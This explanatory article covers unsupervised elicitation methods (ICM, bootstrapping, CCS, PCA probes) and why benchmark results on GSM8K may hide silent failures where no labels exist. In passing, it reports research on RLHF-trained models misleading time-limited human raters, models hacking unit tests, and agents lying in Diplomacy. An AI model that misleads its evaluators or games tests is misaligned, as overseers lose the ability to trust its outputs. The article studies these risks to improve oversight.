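# Silent failure in unsupervised elicitation: why results on GSM8K and similar benchmarks overstate reliability where no labels exist

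## What is unsupervised elicitation, and when is its failure silent?

Unsupervised elicitation is a family of techniques for getting a pretrained language model to perform a task it is already able to do, without giving it any true labels for that task. A true label, or golden label, is the correct answer for an example, as best the dataset's makers could determine. The techniques are meant for tasks that have no such labels because people cannot judge the answers reliably. However, researchers test them on datasets that do have labels, such as GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. A good result on these datasets does not show how well a technique works on tasks without labels, where it may fail without its users noticing.

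### Why human labels stop being enough

A pretrained model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. It learns a good deal about arithmetic, grammar and what people count as true or polite, but it is not trained for any particular task. Developers usually train it further on human labels, which can be example answers for the model to imitate or judgments of the model's own answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a sample of outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

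Both kinds of label carry human error into the model. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model trained to imitate people may reproduce their mistakes, and one trained on ratings may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. They expected larger models to have the same problem, because it comes from the training objective and has little to do with ability.

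*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and how the reward model imitates that judgment. RLHF raises the reward model's score, and correctness rises with it only as far as people can tell right answers from wrong ones. In one experiment, readers had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, with the model arguing for one of them. When the model was wrong, readers sided with it 41.0% of the time before RLHF and 65.1% afterwards, while the model's accuracy barely changed.

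Those figures are in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reported that the reward model was never given the passage, and that the language model was given too short an extract to answer 86–88% of the questions. When they fixed these faults in one of the set-ups, with a newer model and some other changes, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the trial with human readers. They accept that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary practice. That seems right, so the case for doing without human labels rests more on this incentive than on the disputed figures.

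The mechanism matters most for what *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what a set of safety experiments implies about the next AI system. Spotting a bus in a photograph is also fuzzy, but it is easy to supervise. On hard-to-supervise tasks, approval is poor evidence of correctness, and training for approval leaves mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

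### Working without the labels

Unsupervised elicitation uses no human labels. The developer supplies examples and a short description of the task, and the method derives answers from the model's own predictions or from its activations, which are the numbers its layers compute as it processes a text. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input.

As its name suggests, unsupervised elicitation can only draw out skills a model already has. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) gives the example of someone who loves poems about the sun. A model told only to pick the better poem cannot infer that personal preference.

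Easy-to-hard generalization is a related approach, in which the developer trains on easy examples that people have labelled and hopes the result also works on hard ones. For example, in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) train a probe on simple statements that one number is larger than another, then apply it to whole solutions to mathematics problems. This approach uses true labels, but none for the hard task, so its users face the same question about how well it works there.

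Researchers use these methods for two purposes. Some want a model that performs a task better, such as a classifier that marks mathematics correctly or a reward model that can replace human raters. Others want to find out what a model represents as true, whatever it outputs. Burns and colleagues describe the second purpose as discovering "what language models know, distinct from what they say". They imagine agents that learn to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players can benefit from lying. The agents' messages would be unreliable, but their activations might still show whether a message was a lie.

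A probe that accurately reads what a model represents as true will give wrong answers wherever the model is mistaken. For example, if the model represents a popular misconception as true, the probe will label it "True", which is a success for someone studying the model and a failure for someone who wants correct answers. Agreement with true labels therefore directly tests whether a probe gives correct answers, but it tests whether the probe reads the model accurately only where the model has the facts right. The model must also be able to evaluate a statement and be doing so when the probe reads it, and Burns and colleagues say it is not clear when this holds.

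### One GSM8K item, and how to score many

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 human-written math word problems. Each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of them. In the original task, a model writes a solution. Work on unsupervised elicitation mostly uses a variant, GSM8K-verification, in which the model judges whether a proposed solution is correct.

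In one item from Wen and colleagues, a boy called Arnel has ten boxes with the same number of pencils in each. He keeps ten pencils and gives eight to each of five friends. How many pencils were in each box? The proposed solution multiplies five by eight to get 40, adds the ten that Arnel kept to get 50, and divides by ten boxes to get 5. The prompt ends with "I think this Claim is", and the model has to continue with "True" or "False". The correct label is "True". A solution that left out the ten pencils Arnel kept would arrive at 4, and its label would be "False".

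Even for school arithmetic, someone has to decide what makes a solution correct. Cobbe and colleagues trained models to judge correctness using labels based only on the final number, though they noted that some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning. Wen and colleagues also checked the intermediate steps by having another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compare them with the worked solution in the dataset.

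Researchers train a method on one set of examples, the training set, and score it on another, the held-out test set, so that the score reflects more than memory of particular examples. For GSM8K-verification, Wen and colleagues used 2,560 training examples and 2,971 test examples. An unsupervised method works from the training questions without their labels, and the researchers use the test labels to score its answers.

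The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of answers that agree with the true labels. But many methods give each item a score instead of a verdict, and researchers often evaluate these with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two correct solutions score 0.9 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The correct solution scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, so the AUROC is 0.75. Even with this decent ranking, a badly placed cut-off can lower accuracy. If the user calls everything above 0.5 "True", two of the four verdicts are wrong and accuracy is 50%.

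A useless method can also have high accuracy. If 99 of every 100 computer commands are harmless, a detector that labels every command harmless is 99% accurate. Because it flags nothing, its recall (the share of violations it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless commands it flags) are both zero. If it gives every command the same score, its AUROC is 0.5.

All of these measures need true labels, and their value depends on where the labels come from. Labels are in-distribution when their examples come from the same population as the cases the method will be used on. The GSM8K test labels are in-distribution for marking more GSM8K solutions, but not for judging the safety of an AI system's actions.

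### Loud and silent failures

A program that receives text where it expects a number usually fails loudly. It stops and prints an error, and somebody looks for the cause. A classifier given a kind of case it cannot handle still returns a label, often with high confidence. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) contrasts well-designed software, which one would hope gives warnings about unexpected inputs, with machine-learning systems, which "tend to fail silently".

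In image classification, "silent failure" usually refers to a single prediction. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) calls a prediction a silent failure when it is wrong but has a high enough confidence score to pass a confidence-based filter. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, write that deployed vision systems accept confident predictions automatically, which lets confident errors spread. Good calibration does not prevent this, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier is wrong on one in ten of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence.

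Unsupervised elicitation needs a wider definition, in which a silent failure is one that produces no signal users can observe, so they keep relying on the method. Such a failure can affect the whole method, not only occasional predictions. A hospital with a labelled sample can count its classifier's confident errors, even if it cannot tell which future predictions will be confidently wrong. A user without labels cannot count these errors and may not learn that the method has been tracking the wrong property from the start.

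Bowkis and colleagues make the same distinction for AI safety research in general. Researchers may find no way to make the next system safe and know it, which leaves them free to stop. Or they may produce evidence that looks compelling but contains an error nobody has caught, and wrongly believe they have succeeded.

### The gap that nobody can measure

The problem fits in one line:

performance in use = benchmark performance − gap

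Canavan and colleagues argue that the gap is likely to be positive, meaning the method does worse in use than on the benchmark, because the standard datasets lack difficulties that real tasks have. The gap could in principle be negative.

Suppose an unsupervised method scores 90% on a benchmark and then judges 10,000 cases in real use. With correct labels for a random 400 of those cases, we could estimate its accuracy in use to within about five percentage points and compare that with the benchmark score. But no one can produce those labels in the applications these methods are intended for. If someone could do so easily, there would be much less reason to use an unsupervised method.

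The unlabelled cases alone cannot replace the missing labels either. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an extreme example in which every cat becomes a dog overnight and every dog a cat, while the pictures stay the same. A classifier that had been 90% accurate would now be 10% accurate, with the same inputs and outputs as before.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general condition for determining accuracy without labels from use. Suppose we know everything about the labelled source data and how often each kind of input occurs in use. An arbitrary classifier's accuracy in use is then identifiable if and only if this knowledge, together with assumptions about how the data have changed, determines a unique relation between inputs and correct labels in use. Two common assumptions are that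 only the mix of inputs has changed, while their relation to the labels has stayed the same, and that only the proportions of the labels have changed. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which both assumptions fit the same data but imply different error rates. An estimate of accuracy in use therefore depends on an assumption that nobody can fully check without labels.

### A short history

In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find knowledge inside a model without labels. Their method searches the model's activations for a property that, like truth, takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. They presented the work as a proof of concept and hoped such methods might still work if models learned to deceive their human evaluators.

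In June 2025 Wen and colleagues moved from reading a model to training one. They made the much stronger claim that a model trained on labels it generated itself matched one trained on true labels, both on GSM8K-verification and a test of common misconceptions. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) then compared Wen and colleagues' training algorithm with simpler ones in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*.

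Canavan and colleagues, a group that overlaps with both of these, named the threat of silent failure in February 2026. Their example is a detector for AI systems that break the law in ways humans would not notice. They wrote that no one could evaluate the detector on the cases that matter, so its inadequacy "may remain silent until the method fails catastrophically". They added that even a method that passes the harder tests they had built could meet unforeseen difficulties in real use.

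## How can a model be taught a task from its own labels?

Without true labels, a developer needs another way to tell good labels from bad ones. The methods in this section mostly rely on properties that correct labels should have. For example, correct labels should not contradict each other, and anyone who understands the task should be able to predict one label from the rest. A computer can measure both properties without any true labels.

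Two of the methods also rely on few-shot prompting. The developer puts some labelled examples in the prompt, adds a new example at the end, and reads the probabilities the model assigns to "True" and "False" as the next word. The model's weights stay the same, but the examples show it the task. A prompt with no examples is called zero-shot.

### ICM: scoring a set of labels

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), a method from Wen and colleagues, searches for a set of labels that fit together, giving each candidate set a two-part score.

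Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. ICM takes one example out of the set, puts the remaining examples and their labels in the prompt, and finds the probability of the label it took out. It repeats this for every example and adds up the logarithms:

P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, D without example i)

Here D is the set of labelled examples, xᵢ is the text of example i, yᵢ is its label, and p is the pretrained model's probability. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the highest possible P is zero, reached when the model assigns every label a probability of 1 after seeing the others. A high P suggests that the labels all follow one rule that the model recognises.

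Unfortunately, "True" on every example is also a rule. A model that has just read fifty examples marked "True" will expect the next one to be "True" as well, whatever it contains. ICM therefore also counts contradictions:

I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(i, j)

The term c(i, j) is 1 if the labels on examples i and j contradict each other and 0 otherwise. The developer supplies the rule for what counts as a contradiction. In GSM8K-verification, two solutions to the same problem cannot both be "True" if their final answers differ. In a task that compares two responses, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be "True". Wen and colleagues kept the rules this simple because finer logical relations between examples are hard to work out. The double sum includes each pair in both orders, so it counts every contradictory pair twice.

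The full score is:

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

The number α sets how much predictability matters compared with contradictions. Wen and colleagues always start with α = 50 and may lower it to 20 or 30 if the search is too slow.

### A worked example

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
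4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works. A model can hack them by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't do what it is meant to do. Statements 1 and 2 contradict each other, as do 3 and 4. The table shows four ways to label the statements. The probabilities are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

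| Labels on statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label | P | I | U at α = 1 | U at α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −1.43 | −71.3 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −4.82 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 | −14.3 |

Most people would choose the labelling "False, True, False, True". Its labels support each other, because a model given the label that honesty is more harmless than lying will predict that correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests. "False, True, True, False" is logically consistent, but its label on honesty poorly predicts its label on hacking.

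"True, False, True, False" reverses every label in the sensible labelling, but it also follows a single rule, roughly "the worse behaviour is more harmless". Its labels are less probable only because the pretrained model already associates "harmless" with honesty. Neither labelling contains a contradiction, so ICM cannot choose between them on logical consistency alone.

The all-true labelling has the highest probability per label but four counted contradictions. At α = 1 it loses to the sensible labelling, scoring −4.21 against −0.42. At α = 50 it wins, scoring −14.3 against −21.1, because α multiplies its advantage of about 0.22 in P but not the contradiction count. With these numbers the winner changes at α ≈ 18.5, which is below every value that Wen and colleagues use. Other probabilities would change this threshold, but if the contradictory labels are more predictable, a large enough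 α always outweighs the contradictions. In practice, Wen and colleagues found that maximising U alone left many contradictions in the labels, so they added a separate step to repair them.

### How ICM searches for labels

With two possible labels each, 2,560 examples have 2 to the power of 2,560 possible labellings, far too many to score. ICM builds up one labelling step by step:

1. Pick a few examples, usually eight, label them at random, and repair any contradictions.
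2. Pick another example, which may or may not have a label already.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable when the prompt contains all the other labelled examples.
4. Repair any contradictions this causes.
5. Compare U before and after, and decide whether to keep the change.
6. Go back to step 2.

The search can start from random labels because, as Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues explain, even examples with random labels can make the task clearer to the model. They show the task's subject and the form of the answer. Wen and colleagues report that the model had too little context when they started with no examples, and that the search often got trapped in a poor labelling when they started with every example labelled. In step 2, the search is much more likely to select examples that are logically connected to labelled ones, for instance 100 times more likely. The search can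 also return to an example and correct an earlier mistake.

To repair a contradiction between two examples, ICM lists every consistent way of labelling them and picks the one with the highest U. Suppose it has labelled statement 1 "True", and the model now labels statement 2 "True" as well. ICM compares "True, False" with "False, True", so a correct new label can replace a wrong old one, which would remain if ICM simply rejected the new label. Comparing only consistent labellings also deals with the problem of α. For these labellings, I is zero and U is just α times P, so their order is the same whatever the value of α. In the table, the sensible labelling has a higher U than the other two consistent ones at both settings.

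The repair does not guarantee a sensible labelling, however. In Wen and colleagues' pseudocode, ICM adopts the repaired labels only if they raise U. At α = 50, two repairs would turn the all-true labelling into the sensible one, but the sensible labelling has a lower U, so at least one of those repairs must lower U, and ICM would not adopt it.

The decision in step 5 borrows from simulated annealing, a search technique that sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck early. ICM keeps any change that raises U, and keeps a change that lowers U with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the (negative) change in U. The temperature T falls as the search goes on. With Wen and colleagues' settings, T is 10/(1 + 0.99 log n) at step n, with a floor of 0.01.

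Every new example adds another negative term to P. At α = 50, a new label that has probability 0.9 and does not change how predictable the other labels are lowers U by about 5.3. ICM would keep this label 59% of the time at the first step, where T is 10, but only about 0.5% of the time after 10,000 steps, when T is about 1. Late in the search, ICM therefore rarely keeps a new label unless it makes the existing labels more predictable or removes a contradiction. This fits Wen and colleagues' remark that a large α can make the algorithm reject new labels too often.

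When the search ends, the developer can use the labels as examples in a prompt or fine-tune the model on them, which means training it further to produce those labels without examples in the prompt. In their fine-tuning experiments, Wen and colleagues make three passes over the labels.

### The cost of ICM, and a version for larger datasets

To calculate P for n labelled examples, the model must process n prompts, one for each example left out. ICM repeats this every time it evaluates a change. Labelling 2,560 examples one at a time would take at least 3.3 million prompts, and doubling the number of examples roughly quadruples the work. Shrivastava and colleagues report that ICM took hours to label 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model on four high-end graphics processors.

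The prompts also have to hold all the labelled examples, so ICM does not work with long inputs, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a plain-language summary of the method by Wen, Ankner and colleagues.

For larger datasets, Wen and colleagues replace the long prompts with fine-tuning. The pretrained model first labels every example. The developer then divides the examples into several groups, or folds, keeping logically connected examples together. For each fold, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the other folds and uses that copy to relabel the fold left out. The process then repeats with the new labels.

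This version also repairs contradictions more simply. Within each set of logically connected examples, it keeps the label with the highest confidence and changes the others to agree with it. It never calculates U and has no accept-or-reject step. Relabelling each fold from the others is meant to make the labels more predictable from one another, and the repair keeps them consistent.

### Bootstrapping

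Bootstrapping is simpler still. The model labels some examples, those labels go into the prompt for the next round, and the model labels more examples with their help. Shrivastava and colleagues use these steps:

1. Take a random part of the training set and ask the model for zero-shot predictions.
2. Take another random part. For each example in it, build a prompt from eight of the earlier examples, four with the predicted label "True" and four with "False", and record the model's new predictions.
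3. Use the new predictions as the labels in longer prompts, with up to 128 examples, to answer the test questions.

The even split stops the prompt from filling up with a single label, a danger that ICM addresses with its contradiction count. The procedure doesn't check whether the labels in the prompt are right. It relies on them being right often enough to make the task clearer and the next round more accurate.

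Shrivastava and colleagues also describe two additions, one of which keeps only the most confident predictions for the next round, for example the 64 most confident "True" and 64 most confident "False" labels out of 512. They reasoned that ICM may benefit from labelling easy examples first, and that this selection imitates that order with little compute.

The other addition makes the predictions consistent between rounds. It uses a truth score, which is the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False", so a positive score means that the model gives "True" the higher probability. Suppose the model has scored three solutions to the pencil problem from the previous section. Two give 5 pencils per box and have truth scores of 1.2 and −0.3, and one gives 4 and has a truth score of 0.4. The method finds the highest score, 1.2, and marks every solution with the same final answer "True" and every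 other solution "False". If no score is above zero, it marks them all "False".

In this case the repair corrects two of the model's labels. It changes the second solution with answer 5 from "False" to "True" and the solution with answer 4 from "True" to "False". If the solution with answer 4 had scored 1.5, the same rule would have marked both correct solutions "False", and the labels would have been equally consistent.

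Besides prompting the model, the developer can train it by using it to label a batch of 512 examples, fine-tuning it on those labels, and labelling the next batch with the updated model. Bootstrapping needs a fixed number of predictions per example, so the total number of predictions grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. Shrivastava and colleagues labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes with prompts of up to 128 examples.

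Bootstrapping may increase mutual predictability without ever calculating it. The model chooses each new label with earlier labels in the prompt, so it tends to pick labels that fit them.

### CCS: looking for truth in the activations

In contrast-consistent search (CCS), Burns and colleagues train a probe on the model's activations instead of using its answers. They expect few features other than truth to take opposite values for a statement and its negation.

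The developer first turns each yes-no question into a contrast pair. For example, "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). The developer then runs the model on each statement and records the activations at the last token (the last word or word fragment), written φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).

These activations differ because one statement ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because only one of them is true. CCS is looking for the difference in truth, so it tries to remove the effect of the final word. It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" activation, then does the same for the "No" statements.

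For example, suppose there is only one activation. "Yes" adds 10 to it and "No" subtracts 10, while a true statement adds 1 and a false one subtracts 1. If the correct answers to four questions are yes, yes, no and no, the "Yes" statements have activations of 11, 11, 9 and 9, which average 10. The "No" statements have activations of −11, −11, −9 and −9, which average −10. Subtracting each group's average leaves 1, 1, −1 and −1 for the "Yes" statements and −1, −1, 1 and 1 for the "No" statements, so the remaining values depend only on whether the statement is true.

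The subtraction works only if the correct answer is yes for some questions and no for others. If it were yes for all four, every "Yes" statement would have an activation of 11, and subtracting the average would leave zero. Canavan and colleagues point out that, in such a training set, one would expect the subtraction to remove information about truth along with information about the final word.

The probe then converts the adjusted activations, φ̃(x), into a number between 0 and 1:

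p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b)

Here θ is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Burns and colleagues interpret p(x) as the probability that x is true, and choose θ and b to make two losses small.

The consistency loss, [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]², is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it has a useless solution, because a probe that gives 0.5 to every statement has zero loss but doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones.

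The confidence loss is the square of the smaller probability, min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}², so it is zero when the probe gives at least one of the two statements a probability of 0. Minimizing this loss alone can also produce a useless probe, one that gives every statement a probability of 0.

CCS adds the consistency and confidence terms and averages the total over all the pairs. The undecided probe has a loss of 0.25 per pair, all of it from the confidence term. The probe that calls everything false has a loss of 1 per pair, all of it from the consistency term. A probe that gives 0.9 to one statement and 0.1 to its negation has a loss of 0.01.

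Subtracting each group's average prevents another useless solution, a probe that always answers "Yes". Such a probe would give 1 to every "Yes" statement and 0 to every "No" statement, with a total loss of zero. After the subtraction, the average of θ·φ̃(x) + b equals b in both groups, so a linear probe cannot score all the "Yes" statements high and all the "No" statements low.

Burns and colleagues train the probe ten times from random starting points and keep the run with the lowest loss. To answer a question, they average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which both estimate the probability that the answer is yes, and compare the result with 0.5. The training loss doesn't determine which side of 0.5 means "Yes", so this has to be determined another way. A low loss also doesn't show that the probe has found truth, since later work proved that other features can produce a low loss too.

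### PCA on the differences

Burns and colleagues also tried a shortcut with the same contrast pairs. The two statements in a pair are almost identical apart from their truth, so once the averages are gone, most of the remaining difference between their activations should relate to truth. For each pair i, the developer calculates this difference:

dᵢ = φ̃(xᵢ⁺) − φ̃(xᵢ⁻)

In the example with one activation, the differences are 2, 2, −2 and −2. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so the developer uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which the differences are most spread out. This is the unit vector w that maximises Σᵢ (w·dᵢ)². Each question then gets the score w·dᵢ, and zero separates the two answers.

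PCA needs no consistency or confidence loss and no repeated training runs. It works only if truth is the largest source of variation among the differences. If the pairs differed more in some other way, PCA would return the direction for that instead. As with CCS, the developer still has to find out which side of zero means "Yes", because the differences have the same spread along w and −w.

### Training a probe on an easier task

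The easy-to-hard probe can have the same form as a CCS probe, but it learns from true labels on an easy task. Canavan and colleagues train theirs on number comparisons with the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p(x) for a true statement and −log(1 − p(x)) for a false one. If the probe gives a statement a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1 if the statement is true and about 2.3 if it is false.

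After training, the developer applies the probe unchanged to the hard task. The easy labels determine which side of the probe means "True", but they don't show whether the probe has learned something that carries over. For example, if every easy statement has the form "X is larger than Y", a probe that only detects whether the first number is larger would match every label, yet it would be no use for judging a solution to a problem about pencils.

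Canavan and colleagues also combine the two kinds of training by training a single probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard examples and the cross-entropy loss on the easy ones. They hope that the easy labels will rule out irrelevant features and that the CCS loss will keep the probe tied to the task of interest.

### What the methods optimise

ICM and bootstrapping are quite different procedures, but both favour sets of answers to which the pretrained model assigns high joint probability. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines the coherence of a set of answers as the sum of their log-probabilities when the model predicts each answer from the ones before it. ICM's mutual predictability is a similar measure, but the model predicts each answer from all the others, including later ones. Under certain conditions, simple bootstrapping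 approximately samples sets of answers in proportion to their joint probability.

The most likely combination of answers may not contain the most likely answer to each question. Qiu and colleagues imagine a model that predicts which sauces someone puts on burgers and fries. Mayonnaise on both has a probability of 0.3, and every other combination has at most 0.175. But mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers (0.35 against 0.3), and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. Choosing each sauce separately would give mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries, while maximising coherence gives mayonnaise on both.

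In Qiu and colleagues' theory, making a model's answers more coherent helps when the pretrained model is a good approximation of whatever process produces the correct answers. The coherence score doesn't measure whether this condition holds. They also warn against pushing coherence too far. In early runs of their algorithm, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow set, and they suspect that the search was moving towards answers with high coherence and low accuracy. To counter this, they drew half of the new answers using only the original starting context.

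CCS minimises a loss on pairs of probabilities, and PCA maximises the spread of differences between activations. Both quantities can be calculated without true labels, as coherence can, though they do not measure coherence in this sense. Correcting a mistake in GSM8K's answer key could change the measured accuracy of all these methods, but not the ICM score, the CCS loss or the PCA spread, because they are calculated without the answer key.

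## What did GSM8K and the other standard datasets show?

On the standard datasets, models trained on ICM's labels came within about a point of models trained on true labels. Much simpler methods later came almost as close, so these datasets may just be easy for unsupervised elicitation. Some of GSM8K's questions have also probably leaked into pretraining data, and some of its answers are wrong.

### ICM against true labels

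Wen and colleagues tested ICM on GSM8K-verification and three other tasks. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and the model judges whether each proposed answer is correct. Alpaca gives two responses to a user's request, and the model decides which is more helpful and harmless. In the fourth task, the model sees two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and picks the one the man is more likely to have written.

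The experiments used Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K-verification and 70 billion for TruthfulQA and Alpaca. The table gives the percent accuracy of ICM, training on the dataset's own labels, training on labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o (the majority of ten answers per example), and CCS.

| Task | Training / test examples | ICM | Dataset's labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS |
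|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-verification | 2,560 / 2,971 | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 2,560 / 1,000 | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 2,048 / 933 | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Author gender | – | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 | – |

On GSM8K-verification and TruthfulQA, ICM was 1.1 points behind true labels, and results varied by up to about a point between runs. Without examples or training, the same models scored only 48% on GSM8K-verification, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca. CCS was 10 to 28 points behind ICM, even though Wen and colleagues reported its best result across the model's layers.

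Alpaca has no objectively correct answers. Each training label comes from one person, and each test label is the majority vote of four people. ICM's labels therefore predicted the majority opinion slightly better than individual annotators' labels did.

The gender task comes closest to the intended use of unsupervised elicitation, because people are bad at it. Five recruited annotators were right about 60% of the time, while ICM reached 79.7%. The correct answers are known only because the bloggers had stated their own gender. However, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues later found that the model was already about 75% accurate with no examples, compared with about 65% in Wen and colleagues' experiments. They suspect that differences in the prompt explain part of the gap. If 75% is the fairer baseline, ICM improved accuracy by about 5 points rather than 15.

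Wen and colleagues thought their results looked "too good to be true". To make sure that no labels had slipped into training, they reran ICM on a file without any, and one of them replicated the findings independently with different code and a different model. They also tested whether the models might simply tolerate a few wrong labels, using sets of labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had randomly placed errors. Prompts with these labels did substantially worse than prompts with ICM's. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, fit the model's own understanding of the task better.

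They also designed a test that ICM should fail, in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the poems in pairs, with only one in each pair mentioning the sun. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, ICM did no better than guessing, as expected. Wen and colleagues could detect this failure only because they had the true labels.

### Training an assistant without human preferences

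The first version of Wen and colleagues' paper, from June 2025, also described a chat assistant trained without human labels. They used ICM to label 6,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to label the rest of a set of nearly 400,000 pairs. A final reward model trained on all of these labels scored 75.0% on the RewardBench benchmark, compared with 72.2% for one trained on human labels for the same data.

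They then used each reward model to train an assistant from the pretrained Claude 3.5 Haiku. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of its comparisons with the human-supervised one, as scored by the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both were far behind the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had much more training and won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant.

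A later version of the paper replaced this experiment with one on a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, and made a weaker claim. The assistant trained without human labels matched its human-supervised counterpart on average but was worse at mathematics and code.

The reward model results in the later version help explain the change. With 5,000 training pairs, ICM slightly outperformed human labels on Claude 3.5 Haiku but did worse on average on Claude 4 Sonnet. The difference was clear on two difficult parts of RewardBench, one about chat and one about mathematics, where most of the reward models scored close to chance but the one built from Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 human labels reached 66%. ICM looks better when human labels are scarce. With 5,000 unlabelled pairs, it beat training on 512 human labels by 15.2% on Claude 3.5 Haiku and 6% on Claude 4 Sonnet.

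Wen and colleagues explain that good human labels can teach a model something new, which an unsupervised method cannot. They still expect unsupervised methods to do better once models are broadly better than people at the tasks. They may be right, but the stronger model in this experiment gained more from human labels, so the evidence for their expectation comes from tasks where human labels are poor.

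### From mathematics to morals

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral judgment with four pretrained models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. One dataset was Norm Bank, about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments on questions such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. ICM takes a lot of compute, so the study used a sample of 2,024 judgments. ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with every model, about as good as or better than fine-tuning on human labels.

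The gains were less even on ETHICS, a benchmark divided by moral framework. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ICM raised accuracy from 65% to 86% on everyday moral judgments, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian ones, where the model decides which of two situations is more pleasant.

The third test combined 38 statements about human rights with 213 groups of people to check whether a model recognises the same rights for everyone. Pretrained models failed on 12.0% of the statements, chat models on 9.9% and ICM on 4.1%. This test may suit ICM unusually well, because mutual predictability favours giving similar statements the same label, and most of the statements differ only in the group they name. ICM's lower failure rate could therefore come from more consistent labelling as well as from a better understanding of rights.

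Alizadeh and colleagues also trained reward models on Norm Bank. Those trained with ICM were 71.3–75.4% accurate, about as accurate as the human-supervised ones, and the resulting assistant won 71.7% of comparisons with its human-supervised counterpart. The version of the paper they presented at a conference on safe and ethical AI omits this experiment.

These results extend ICM to a subject where labels are expensive and people disagree. But the "true" labels in Norm Bank record what crowd workers thought, and the dataset is presented as a description of opinion. A high score shows that ICM can recover common moral opinions, which appear many times in the human writing used to train models. It doesn't show what ICM would do where the common opinion is mistaken.

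### Simpler methods did almost as well

Wen and colleagues thought mutual predictability was the main reason for ICM's success. In January 2026, Shrivastava and colleagues tested this by building simpler methods that never calculate it. They used the same datasets and similar settings, but took ICM's scores from the original paper because they had trouble reproducing them.

The simplest method puts a few examples with random labels in the prompt. Four such examples raised accuracy over a prompt with none by about 10 points on GSM8K-verification and about 13 on TruthfulQA. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one point of prompts with true labels. Random labels carry no information about the right answers, so these gains must come from making the task clearer.

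On GSM8K-verification, accuracy with random labels levelled off at about 61%, compared with about 68% for prompts with 16 true labels. Bootstrapping helped, but it took at least two rounds to make much difference. On the gender task, bootstrapping matched prompts with true labels when it also enforced consistency or kept only the most confident predictions.

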